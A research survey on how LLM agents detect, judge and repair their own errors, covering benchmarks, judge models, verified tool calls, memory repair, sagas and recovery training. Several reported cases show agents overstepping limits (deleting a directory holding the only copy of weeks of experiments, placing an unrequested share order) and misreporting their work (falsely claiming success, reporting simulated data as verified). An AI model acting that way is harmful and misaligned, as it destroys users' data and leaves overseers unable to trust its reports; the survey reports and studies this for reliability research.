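Review helps only if u/v, the chance of fixing a wrong answer divided by the chance of spoiling a right one, is greater than a/(1 − a), the ratio of right answers to wrong ones before review. On the mathematics problems, a/(1 − a) is about 3 for GPT-3.5 and 21 for GPT-4, so review helps GPT-4 only if it is more than 21 times as likely to fix a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one.

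Later research has shown that "cannot" was too strong. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the written reasoning of openly downloadable models. The models, including ones not trained to reason at length, often corrected these errors later in the same answer without feedback.

Models are still worse at catching their own errors than errors from other sources. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), most models overlooked errors in their own output that they caught when the same errors came from outside, so they did not lack the knowledge to spot them. The paper suggests that training data is one cause. In several collections of example answers used to train models without reasoning modes, the typical answer contained no words such as "But" or "However", which signal a change of mind and can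 set off a correction.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that self-correction methods can raise accuracy, especially on complex problems, but that reasoning models gained little from them and took much longer. The prompts to self-verify in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task had a similarly small effect on thinking models. A separate review may add little because reasoning models often revise their approach before they answer.

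These studies all measured average accuracy on questions, so they don't show whether review makes repeated runs more alike. Agents seem to have the same weakness, though. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that agents tested on the ReflecTool-Bench benchmark were worse at detecting and repairing their own errors than at recognising external ones.

### After the first mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs of agents based on Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models. Of these, 1,851 came from Terminal-Bench, 565 from SWE-bench and 102 from BixBench, a test of biological data analysis. The average run had 33 steps on Terminal-Bench and 28 on SWE-bench.

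Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A decision counted as a mistake if it changed something, was wrong given the information the agent had at the time, and led away from a solution. Language models then checked whether the agent ever acknowledged the mistake during the run.

After a first mistake, the agent solved the task in 30.5% of runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. When the agent did notice, it had usually just received an error message. Without one, it caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

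Wrong steps also clustered. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. On Terminal-Bench, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this difference may reflect difficulty, because wrong steps would cluster in the hardest runs even if none caused another. Sinha and colleagues' artificial histories are better evidence that mistakes cause further mistakes.

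If each step depended only on the one before, a series of wrong steps would last 1.7 steps on average in software engineering and 2.4 on Terminal-Bench. An agent would soon take reasonable steps again, but they would build on a mistake it had not undone. Consistent with this, 84.1% of failed runs ended on a step that looked correct, so an operator who read only the end of such a run would see no sign of a problem.

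The two largest groups of runs were software engineering and Terminal-Bench, which the paper calls computer use. In software engineering, agents failed to identify the mistake through their own reasoning in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time. On Terminal-Bench, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, which is scarcer in terminal tasks. In programming, a failing test shows the agent that its code is wrong, and a passing test confirms the repair, even if the agent never works out what its original mistake was.

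That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. The two benchmarks also differ in their tasks, and the runs came from different mixtures of models. Rahman and colleagues call the findings on recovery, self-detection and differences between fields "directional" because they come from smaller samples than the rest of the study. They don't report how often repeated runs of a task had different outcomes.

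A test that checks only the finished task can miss harm done along the way. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks of computation, but the benchmark scored the run as solved. Across all the runs, researchers found 65 unsafe actions, 75% of them irreversible. In 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk, and a search for suspicious keywords missed 77% of the actions.

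Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) report more hopeful results in *When to Intervene?*, a study of 1,403 errors by agents that operated desktop programs and websites. The agents recovered from 725 of these errors without help, typically within two or three steps. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. In 172 cases the agent recovered without showing signs of noticing the error. For example, an agent that keeps switching between two product pages may eventually pick the right product.

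The results look better partly because Duan and colleagues count an error as recovered once its immediate effect is gone, whereas Rahman and colleagues require the agent to solve the whole task. In Duan and colleagues' data, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error. They completed 18.0% when they recovered from only some, which was no better than the 20.6% when they recovered from none. One error an agent misses can therefore cancel the benefit of several it catches. Each model attempted each task at most once, so this study doesn't measure consistency either.

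### Another model as the judge

If an agent overlooks its own mistakes, a second model could read the record of the run and point them out. Rahman and colleagues tested this with TRAVERSE, a set of 1,423 agent runs with the first mistake marked. They asked six leading models to judge whether each run had failed and, if so, where it first went wrong. The first two columns of figures show how often a judge named exactly the right step in a failed run. The last two concern only whether a software run had failed.

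| Judge | Right step, software | Right step, terminal | Failed software runs caught | Flagged software runs that had failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 70.6% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 62.1% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 31.7% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 82.0% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 66.2% | 63.7% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 73.6% | 58.2% |

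Even the best judge found the first mistake in less than a third of the long runs, compared with 63.2% of the much shorter science runs. But judges were often close. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake in about half of the failed runs in each group of long runs. That is close enough to help a person reading the record, but may be too far off for software that has to choose a checkpoint from before the mistake.

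The judges often misjudged whether a run had failed, although the paper describes this as much easier than finding the mistake. On the software runs, the six judges were right about 57% to 64% of the time. Flagging every run as failed would have been right 51% of the time, because about half of them had failed. GPT-5.5's figures imply that it flagged 82% of the failed software runs but also about 55% of the correct ones. On the terminal runs, it flagged about 80% of the correct ones. The judges' F1 scores, which combine the last two columns of the table, reached 88% on the terminal runs. Flagging every run would have scored 86%, because three quarters of those runs had failed.

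*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on every step instead of only the first mistake. People labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 mostly shorter runs as helpful, neutral or wrong. The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash in thinking mode, matched 81.6% of the labels, but it correctly located the first error, or correctly found none, in only 65.8% of runs. The models tended to call wrong steps correct. They had even more trouble with neutral steps, such as opening a valid web address that turns out to be unavailable, because their value often becomes clear only later.

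Training can improve a judge. Rahman and colleagues used 1,904 labelled runs to train Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters. It first learned from written analyses of each step, then from rewards for its own analyses. The design of the reward mattered because most steps are correct. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, and R_i the share of wrong steps that it labels wrong. If the reward were the average of the two, a model could earn 0.5 by calling every step correct. The team therefore used the product for runs that contained a mistake:

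reward = 0.7 · R_c · R_i + 0.3 · (1 if the verdict on the whole run is right, otherwise 0)

Calling every step correct on such a run makes R_i zero and earns nothing. According to the paper, Scout located mistakes better than the much larger judges, including on science runs, though it was not trained on science.

Rahman and colleagues then used Scout to choose among complete runs. On Terminal-Bench, they had five runs for each of 89 tasks. A single run succeeded 81.8% of the time, while the run that Scout rated highest succeeded 90.2% of the time. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the success rate was 84.3%. On SWE-bench, with about three runs per task, Scout raised the success rate from 75.6% to 78.0%.

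This is ensembling with a judge in place of a vote, and it needs a fresh start for every run. It can help only on tasks where some runs succeed and others fail, so the gain on Terminal-Bench implies that at least 8% of the tasks had mixed outcomes. The gain doesn't show that Scout could help an agent that has only one run. Rahman and colleagues suggest using a judge during a run, so that the agent can stop and back out of a mistake, but did not test this.

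Fan and colleagues also found that labels for single steps help in choosing among an agent's runs. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode as the judge to pick one of eight runs for each GAIA task. Picking by the judge's verdict on the whole run gave 56.6% success, and using the step labels as well raised this to 64.2%. A majority vote gave 49.1%, and a perfect judge would have reached 77.4%.

### Evidence that agents overlook

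The environment can reveal errors that neither the agent nor a judge would find by rereading the text, but the agent has to recognise the evidence. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this on 24 tasks with simulated files, bookings, messages and similar services. It used three pairs of models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary one. Most trials included one introduced fault. Three kinds of fault produced an explicit error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed setting. In the fourth kind, the tool returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%.

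Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message, 58.8% of those with a wrong value, and 26.8% of those in which the call had succeeded. If their false-alarm rate is the same in all three kinds of trial, they noticed about 88% of the explicit errors but only 44% of the wrong values. In a test of agents that make several tool calls in parallel, *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) also reports that leading models struggle with tool failures that produce no explicit error.

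The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts, though they changed their next action more often. The two Claude models noticed 59.6% of the wrong values when instructed to check after every call whether the result was what they expected, and 60.6% without the instruction. A language model judged from the agents' text whether they had noticed a fault, so an agent that suspected one but didn't mention it counted as having missed it.

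Kraishan also repeated each trial. Without any fault, two runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After reading a wrong value, agents reached the state of a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, which is within that normal variation. Without the repeated runs, he might have blamed the faults for differences that occur anyway. However, the wrong value changed only what the agent read, not the stored data, so an agent could leave the files correct and still give the user a wrong number.

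Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for overlooked evidence in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those 68 runs no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

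The paper opens with an example from another collection. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Reading the recipient's name would have revealed the mistake.

An agent, a tool or a checking program flagged a problem in 31% of the 95 runs, but this did not save any of them. The agent usually tried again or made a new plan, which never fully removed the error. A new plan typically changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief, so the agent soon got stuck in the same way.

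These percentages don't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the sample contains only failed runs. If an agent had noticed and fixed its error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the study. Another weakness is that a language model, Claude, annotated all the runs, and Wang and colleagues report no comparison with people who followed the same instructions. In 88 of the runs, people had earlier marked the decisive mistake for another project. Claude placed the start of the error within one step of that mark 59% of the time, though the two marks had slightly different meanings.

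Wang and colleagues also judged that returning the agents to the moment before the error, without changing anything outside them, would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, and they argue that the agents would have repeated it. That is likely for faulty instructions, but a model that plans again may produce a different plan, and only repeated runs could show how often it does. None of the runs harmed an outside system, so the figure of 35 also doesn't account for harm that a restore can't undo, such as from emails or payments already sent.

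The typical error entered 18% of the way through the run and became visible much later, which suggests checking for errors before their effects show. Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge that read the overlooked evidence could have addressed 74% of the failures, and that checking beliefs against the environment before acting on them could have addressed 43%. They have not rerun the agents to test either measure.

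### Checking whether an action took effect

An agent can obtain evidence on purpose by looking at the result of each action. The check should cover everything the action was supposed to achieve. If an agent records an invoice, for example, finding a new row in the table is not enough, because the amount may be missing. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* describes a wrapper that makes such a check whenever the response to a call is unclear. The check has three possible results:

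- **True:** everything is in place, so the wrapper reports success.
- **False:** the effect is missing or incomplete, so the wrapper repeats the call.
- **Unknown:** the state is still unclear, so the wrapper waits and looks again.

The experiment used a simulator with two tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. It compared the wrapper with an agent that repeated failed calls without first checking whether they had taken effect. The table gives the results at the highest of three fault levels, where 35% of calls timed out after the request had gone out.

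| Task | Success without checks | Success with checks | Runs with duplicate effects, without checks | Runs with duplicate effects, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating a customer | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Recording an invoice | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

Checking, rather than retrying, produced most of the benefit. In a separate comparison on the first task, the agent succeeded in about 58% of runs without checks, about 80% with checks but no retries, and about 72% with both. With so few runs, the last two figures may not differ meaningfully, but the result suggests that a retry creates a new chance of error. All these figures are averages over 25 runs per setting with one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite. Because the faults differed from run to run, the figures don't isolate the model's own inconsistency.

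A check that compares an action's result with what the agent intended can detect that the action went wrong, but not that the intention was wrong. If the agent chose the wrong supplier and then paid it, the check would report a success.

### Errors stored in memory

An agent may form a wrong intention because a record in its memory is outdated. In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 sessions of programming agents with real users and found 40 probable cases in which an agent kept relying on outdated information despite evidence against it.

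They then measured how much a single false record matters, using 150 programming tasks and the model GPT-5.6 Sol. In one example, the agent's memory wrongly lists a branch of the code as unprotected, so the agent tries to overwrite it by force. The first three rows of the table differ only in that record.

| State of the record | Correct and safe outcomes | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
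| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| False | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Deleted | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| False at first, then verified and repaired by StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

Deleting the false record prevented most of the unsafe actions but hardly helped the agent finish its tasks, because it still needed the information. StateWise replaces the record instead:

1. Before an action with lasting effects, it removes or changes one remembered record at a time and asks the agent to plan again. If the proposed action changes, it depends on that record.
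2. It checks each such record against the current state of the system. If the record concerns something only a person can know, such as a developer's preference, it asks.
3. It corrects the stored record and keeps the old version and the evidence for the change.
4. The agent makes a new plan, and a final check examines the new action before it goes ahead.

In the example, StateWise finds that the branch is protected and corrects the record, so the agent submits its change for review instead. StateWise did better with a false record than the ordinary agent did with a correct one, so some of its benefit must come from the extra checks, not just the repair.

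On a second set of 150 tasks, StateWise reached 88.7% correct and safe outcomes, far more than simpler remedies did. An agent told to inspect the current state reached only 42.0%, because it chose for itself when and what to inspect. CRITIC, in which a model revises its work using feedback from tools, reached 48.0%, with unsafe actions in 28.0% of runs. Asking a person to approve each action prevented all unsafe actions, but only 36.0% of outcomes were correct, because blocking an action gives the agent no guidance on what to do instead.

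A false record also affects every later task that uses it. Peng and colleagues ran 32 sequences of four tasks and cleared everything except the agent's memory between tasks. With the false record, the agent got 1.0% of the later tasks right. After StateWise had handled the first task, the agent got 92.7% right, about as many as with a correct memory from the start. A vote over several runs would not have removed the errors, because every run would have read the same false record. A reset that restored the agent's memory along with everything else would have restored the false record too.

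The test conditions were favourable, since the team altered one record at a time and simulated the developers' answers. The team also did not report how much outcomes varied across repeated runs of the same task. StateWise also needs a trustworthy source for each fact. An agent can look up whether a branch is protected, but it may have no source for what a customer agreed to on the phone.

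## Repairing an error without going back

An agent often has to repair an error from the damaged state, because no checkpoint covers a customer's bank account or another company's booking system. Suppose an agent has booked a family's hotel for the wrong week. Cancelling is an inverse action if it is free, and a compensation if the hotel keeps a $60 fee. If the booking is non-refundable, the agent can only change the rest of the plan to fit it, for example by asking whether the family could travel a week later.

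An agent needs a suitable tool to carry out an inverse action. For a compensation, it also needs details of the original action, such as the booking reference, and for a new plan it usually needs a decision from the person who set the task. After any of these repairs, the agent still has to finish the rest of the trip.

### Sagas

A database transaction that runs for hours can hold up everyone else who needs the same data. In their 1987 paper *Sagas*, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a transaction into short ones, T₁ to Tₙ. Each takes effect at once and has a compensating transaction, C₁ to Cₙ. The system then aims for one of two sequences:

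T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁

The first is a complete run. In the second, the step after Tⱼ has failed, and the system compensates for the finished steps in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Unlike restoring a checkpoint, running a saga erases nothing, so the records show both the booking and its cancellation, and other people may have acted on the booking in between.

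A saga relies on its compensations, which can fail like any other action. If each one works 98% of the time, undoing ten steps leaves a clean state in only 82% of cases.

An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so a developer can't write down the sequence and its compensations in advance. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, let the software around the agent build the saga during the run:

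1. The software logs every tool call with its inputs and result.
2. When a call fails and the fault looks temporary, the software waits and tries again.
3. If that doesn't help, a language model looks for another tool that could do the same job.
4. If no tool works, the software undoes the logged actions in reverse order.
5. It adds a summary of the failure and the reversals to the agent's context, and the agent decides how to continue.

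The summary keeps the agent's history consistent with the actual state of the world, which mattered in experiments by Pakhomov and colleagues. To reverse a flight booking, the software has to identify the tool that cancels flights and give it the confirmation number from the booking. Developers can declare which tool reverses which when they set up the agent or describe the tool. Otherwise, a language model works this out.

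Perera and colleagues tested RAC mainly with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In three new scenarios, something went wrong that the task description had not mentioned. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded. SagaLLM is an earlier system in which a language model plans the whole task and its compensations beforehand.

| Scenario | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
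|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines in a factory schedule break down for a while | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| The machines break down for good | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings always fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In every scenario, SagaLLM succeeded in some runs and failed in others, but three runs are too few to show how often it would fail. In an extra test of the permanent breakdown, run without a token limit, it replanned ten times, used 5 million tokens and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. The comparison is not entirely fair to SagaLLM, because its published code did not run and Perera and colleagues had to modify it. A stronger model did not always help either, as RAC with GPT-5.4 failed the flight scenario in all three runs.

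On the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, RAC and SagaLLM both had success rates of at least 99%, averaged over three rounds. But the benchmark also counts a run as a success if the agent correctly hands the customer over to a person. RAC completed the task itself in 99% of runs and SagaLLM in 2%. RAC used 176,000 tokens per task and SagaLLM used 100,000.

Two of RAC's design choices would be risky in practice. If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it assumes the tool has no side effects, since otherwise it would have to stop at harmless calls such as printing a line of text. An agent could therefore email a customer a confirmation, undo the bookings after a later failure, and leave the email uncorrected. RAC also undoes everything in the log, including correct work. If nine bookings succeed and the tenth fails, it cancels all nine, although the customer might want to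 keep them.

### Repair after an uncertain outcome

Compensation requires the agent to know what it has done, and after a timeout it may not know. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents recover when a service carries out a request but the confirmation is lost.

An agent that can't do a task at all would also fail it after a fault, and this would look like poor recovery. The team therefore ran every trial twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with the fault, and counted recovery only where the normal run had succeeded:

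recovery rate = P(success with the fault | success without it)

The main study tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, in 2,880 pairs of runs across 12 tasks, such as renewing a subscription or making a bank transfer. The models succeeded in 83.5% of normal runs and recovered in 46.7% of the pairs that counted. The rates depended on how the software around the model handled the failed call.

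| Method | Recovery rate | Trials with a duplicate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Retry up to three times | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Retry with an idempotency key | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Retry with a local log of the agent's calls | 43.9% | 51.7% |

The log made little difference because it recorded what the agent had sent but not what had taken effect. The average for idempotency keys combines very different results from the 12 services. Only three recognised the keys, and on those the agents recovered every time without creating a duplicate. Another three prevented duplicates without using the keys, for instance because the database rejected a second copy. On the other six, the keys made no difference.

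Sah and colleagues repeated each task with 20 seeds for every combination of model, method and framework. They report averages, but some results are extreme enough to show consistency too. On five of the unprotected services, retrying duplicated the action in all 400 trials, so those failures reflect bias rather than variance.

Newer models did no better under the same rules. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 succeeded in 79.2% of normal runs, but recovered in only 21.5% of cases with plain retries and 33.2% with keys. Changing the services helped far more than changing the model. When the team made all 12 services recognise keys, recovery rose to 97.2% with no duplicates. Most of the remaining failures were empty or invalid responses from the models.

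In these tests, the software computed the key from the task and the details of the call, so the model could not omit or change it. But two intended payments of the same amount to the same person within one task would get the same key, and the bank would ignore the second. Adding a step number to the key would avoid this, provided a retry kept the same number.

Keys solve only part of the problem. The team also interrupted the two newer models at different moments in four tasks that involve several changes. The table gives the recovery rates.

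| Method | Fault before any change | Fault halfway through | Confirmation lost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with a key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check the state, then retry if needed | 77% | 26% | 75% |

A key lets a service recognise a repeated request, but it doesn't repair a half-finished one. In one task, an interrupted version-control command left behind a lock file that blocked every further attempt. Checking helped with only one of the four faults that left an operation half-finished. In that case, a query showed that a new service was already running, so the agent could move straight on to redirecting traffic to it. In the other three, either the query didn't reveal the partial change or the agent had no permitted way to fix it. Sah and colleagues added the checking method after the main study, so its results are exploratory.

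### Acting only on what the evidence allows

An agent may have several duties left when one call times out. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, propose that the software keep a list B of every state the world could be in, given what the agent has seen. After an action a and an observation o, the list becomes

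B(t+1) = { f(s, a) : s ∈ B(t), obs(s, a) = o }

where f(s, a) is the state that follows from s, and obs(s, a) is what the agent would then see. In words, the software works out what each possible state would lead to and drops those that contradict the observation. It allows an action only if the action is safe in every state on the list. Probabilities help to choose among the allowed actions, but can't make a forbidden one acceptable.

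Suppose an agent tries to create an invoice and the call times out. The service doesn't support keys, but it finishes any request within ten minutes and its records are always up to date. There are three possibilities: the request was lost, the invoice exists, or the service is still working on it. The agent looks up the invoice and finds nothing, which rules out the second. Trying again could still create two invoices, so the software forbids it. Meanwhile, the agent can do work that doesn't depend on the invoice. After ten minutes it looks again. If there is still no invoice, the request must have been lost, and the agent may retry. This is possible only because the agent knows the longest delay, as Li proved in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*

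Zhu and colleagues ran two language models on 58 pairs of trials. Every trial used the same safety check, but in one trial of each pair the model also received a planning program's recommendation for the next action. A completion counted only if the evidence proved that the task was done and that no pending request could still upset it. The models reached 30 such completions with recommendations and 9 without, and proposed 272 actions instead of 399. Each trial ran once, so the study doesn't measure consistency.

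Elaborate planning may not be necessary. In a separate test without language models, the planner and three simpler policies each completed 28 of 37 cases. Zhu and colleagues did not give the language models advice from a simpler policy, so any sensible recommendation might have helped as much as the planner's. The method also requires a full list of possible outcomes and delays, which the team supplied but few real services publish.

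### Recovery from agents' own mistakes

When an agent changes the wrong customer's phone settings, the tool reports success, whereas a timeout at least signals that something may be wrong. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) studied recovery from such unsignalled errors in *SecondChance*. Ten open models made 4,568 attempts at tasks from three benchmarks: τ²-bench, AppWorld and BFCL, in which a scripted user makes a series of requests. The team searched these attempts for unwanted changes to the stored data and selected 129 errors. For each, they saved the state immediately after the error and the history the agent had seen.

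Twelve models then took over from these checkpoints with four levels of help:

- no help
- a notice that an earlier action was a mistake
- the notice and the location of the wrong action
- a repair plan, which also described what the action had changed, gave a tested way to undo it if one existed, and explained when to involve the user

The two OpenAI models in the main study did not run on AppWorld. That leaves 5,760 continuations, one for each combination of checkpoint, model and level of help.

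For a complete recovery, the agent had to correct the error, leave other protected data intact and finish the task. On τ²-bench, it also had to tell the simulated customer about the error, follow company policy and make no false claims. The table gives the share of runs that corrected the error, followed by the share that recovered completely.

| Model | No help | Notice | Location | Repair plan |
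|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 21% / 16% | 21% / 15% | 27% / 16% | 43% / 27% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3% / 3% | 4% / 4% | 3% / 3% | 16% / 12% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1% / 1% | 1% / 1% | 1% / 1% | 14% / 3% |
| All 12 models | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 11% / 5% |

Even telling most models which action was wrong barely changed their results, so better error detection alone would do little for them. GPT-6.1-sol was an exception on τ²-bench, where its rate of complete recovery rose with each level of help, from 21% to 24%, 29% and then 34%. It ran at a low reasoning setting, so it might do better at a higher one.

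Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues tried to establish whether each error could be fixed. They fixed 57 errors themselves, proved from the benchmark's code that 15 could not be fixed, and could not determine whether the other 57 were fixable. On the fixable errors in τ²-bench and BFCL, GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely in 54% of runs with a plan and 32% without one, while nine of the 12 models corrected nothing without a plan. Across all three benchmarks, 12 of the 57 fixable errors were not corrected by any model.

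Dokme and colleagues count an error as "unfixable" if no action restores the original records. In one case, a user wanted to add a company's shares to a watchlist. The agent had no tool for this, so it ordered a share and told the user that the company was on the list. The agent could cancel the order, but the cancelled order would stay in the records, which makes the error unfixable. Most customers would probably accept the cancellation, so some of these errors are compensable rather than irreversible.

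**Points of no return.** For 30 of the BFCL attempts, the team also tried to work out when a fix stopped being possible. In nine, the wrong action itself made a fix impossible, so only a check beforehand could have helped. In 14, a fix remained possible until the end, and the other seven were unclear. None of the 23 clear cases had a window for repair that closed a few steps after the error, as happens with an email service that holds messages for a few seconds before sending them. Such windows may be rare in BFCL because its simulated apps involve no real people or deadlines.

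With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten errors on τ²-bench but never recovered completely, because it left the customer's request unfulfilled each time. A control experiment suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the tasks themselves. On 18 fixable BFCL errors, ten open models fully recovered in 27 of 180 runs with a plan, and in 33 when the plan listed the exact corrective calls. They finished the task in 83 runs when the test software had already corrected the error and in 64 from a clean start, so they failed more than half the time even without an error to repair.

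On AppWorld, 84 continuations passed the benchmark's own test of the task, but 40 of them left the original error uncorrected. In some cases, that error was a duplicate payment.

Some repairs did not last. Agents with a plan corrected the error in 168 runs but later undid the correction in 18 of them. Agents also brought the error back in 20 of the 180 runs in which the software had corrected it for them. A correction therefore needs another check at the end of the run.

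Without a plan, only GPT-6.1-sol often admitted the error to the customer. It did so in 74% of runs on the fixable τ²-bench errors, and no other model did so in more than 6%. Admitting an error did not guarantee a repair. With a plan, gpt-oss-20b told the customer about the error in 61% of these runs but corrected none of them.

**Repeated runs.** The main study ran each combination only once, so it measures average recovery. In an appendix, Dokme and colleagues report three runs for each of the 37 fixable errors in τ²-bench and BFCL, but they give only totals. The totals still give a range for the number of errors a model recovered from all three times. On the 18 τ²-bench errors, GPT-6.1-sol with a plan recovered completely in 44 of 54 runs. The ten failures must have involved between four and ten errors, so it recovered from between eight and 14 errors all three times. Without help, it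 recovered completely in 20 of 54 runs, so it recovered from at most six errors all three times.

Two models from one company differed greatly in the same runs. GPT-5.5 never recovered completely on τ²-bench without help, although it passed the tasks' own test in 36 of 54 runs. When given a plan, it recovered completely in 21 runs.

### Choosing between repairs

The benchmarks define in advance what counts as repaired, but in practice an error may have several reasonable repairs. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that installs an update from a hacked server, which lets attackers use the computer. The agent could disconnect the machine, remove the update, restore a backup, or wipe the disk and change every password. These options differ in speed, thoroughness and side effects.

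Li and colleagues collected 1,130 comparisons between two repair plans for a written scenario to find out what people value in a repair. Participants rated each plan on eight qualities, such as speed, focus and respect for the user's choices, and then picked the better plan. They tended to favour fast, narrowly targeted repairs over thorough ones. Their preferences also varied with the scenario. For example, good communication counted for more in scenarios about mental health support.

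A model trained on these choices then selected among an agent's candidate plans in 50 simulated desktop incidents. People who compared the results rated it 120 Elo points above the agent alone and 45 above an agent that used the list of qualities directly. Under the formula for Elo, a rating system used in chess, people would prefer the trained model's repair to the plain agent's about two-thirds of the time, and to the repair by the agent with the list 56% of the time.

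These preferences do not show that the repairs worked or that the agent would choose the same repair again. A popular repair can also be a poor one. For example, removing the malicious update is quick and focused, but any passwords the attackers copied would still work. When two participants judged the same pair, their agreement was only slightly better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If there is time, an agent should therefore offer the options to the person affected instead of relying on an average preference.

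### Repair on the desktop

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that operate a desktop computer can rescue their own failed runs. The researchers collected 619 failures from six agents, located the decisive mistake in each, and restored the computer to a total of 2,250 states, each 0 to 25 steps after the mistake. The agent had three attempts to continue from each state, without a warning. In one failure, Kimi-K3 had to repeat a customer's usual restaurant order but could not open the order history at step 3. It carried on and falsely reported success at step 43.

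GPT-5.5 did best, finishing at most 25.5% of cases in one or more of three attempts (pass@3). This metric doesn't measure consistency. At a score of 25.5%, the average success rate of a single attempt could be anywhere from 8.5% to 25.5%. All the cases come from runs the agent had already failed, so they are harder for it than ordinary tasks.

Recognising the mistake made only a small difference. Averaged over the six agents, runs in which the agent recognised a problem succeeded 15.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the other runs. Agents often named a problem but left the damaged data as it was, or repaired only some of its consequences.

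Waiting seems to make repair harder. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, with shorter tasks and 1,216 cases. Averaged over three runs, Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 55.1% of tasks when it took over immediately after the mistake and 33.5% when it took over five steps later, and every other agent they tested also did worse with the later start. Hu and colleagues found no such steady decline, but their later starting points came from a different mix of failures, since only longer runs reached them.

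### Training agents to recover

Both teams also trained agents on examples of recovery. Hu and colleagues had a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, continue failed runs with a hint about the wrong step. If it kept failing, the team gave it more detailed hints and eventually let another model try once. They kept the first continuation that passed an automatic check and removed the hints from it. After training on 8,577 such examples, the model learned to repair mistakes without being warned about them.

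The control was a copy of the model trained on the same amount of text from successful runs of the same tasks. The first two columns of figures cover the original model's own failures. The last two show how many tasks the model completed from a fresh start in at least one of three attempts.

| Training | Recognised the error | Recovered at least once in three attempts | MyPCBench | Odysseys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
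| None | 19.9% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

Training on recovery examples helped much more than training on successful runs, but the model still rarely recovered fully from the saved failures. The gain was larger on fresh tasks, perhaps because the trained model corrects its own small mistakes before they spread. The benefit also extended beyond familiar applications to Odysseys, a set of tasks on live websites, which were not part of the training.

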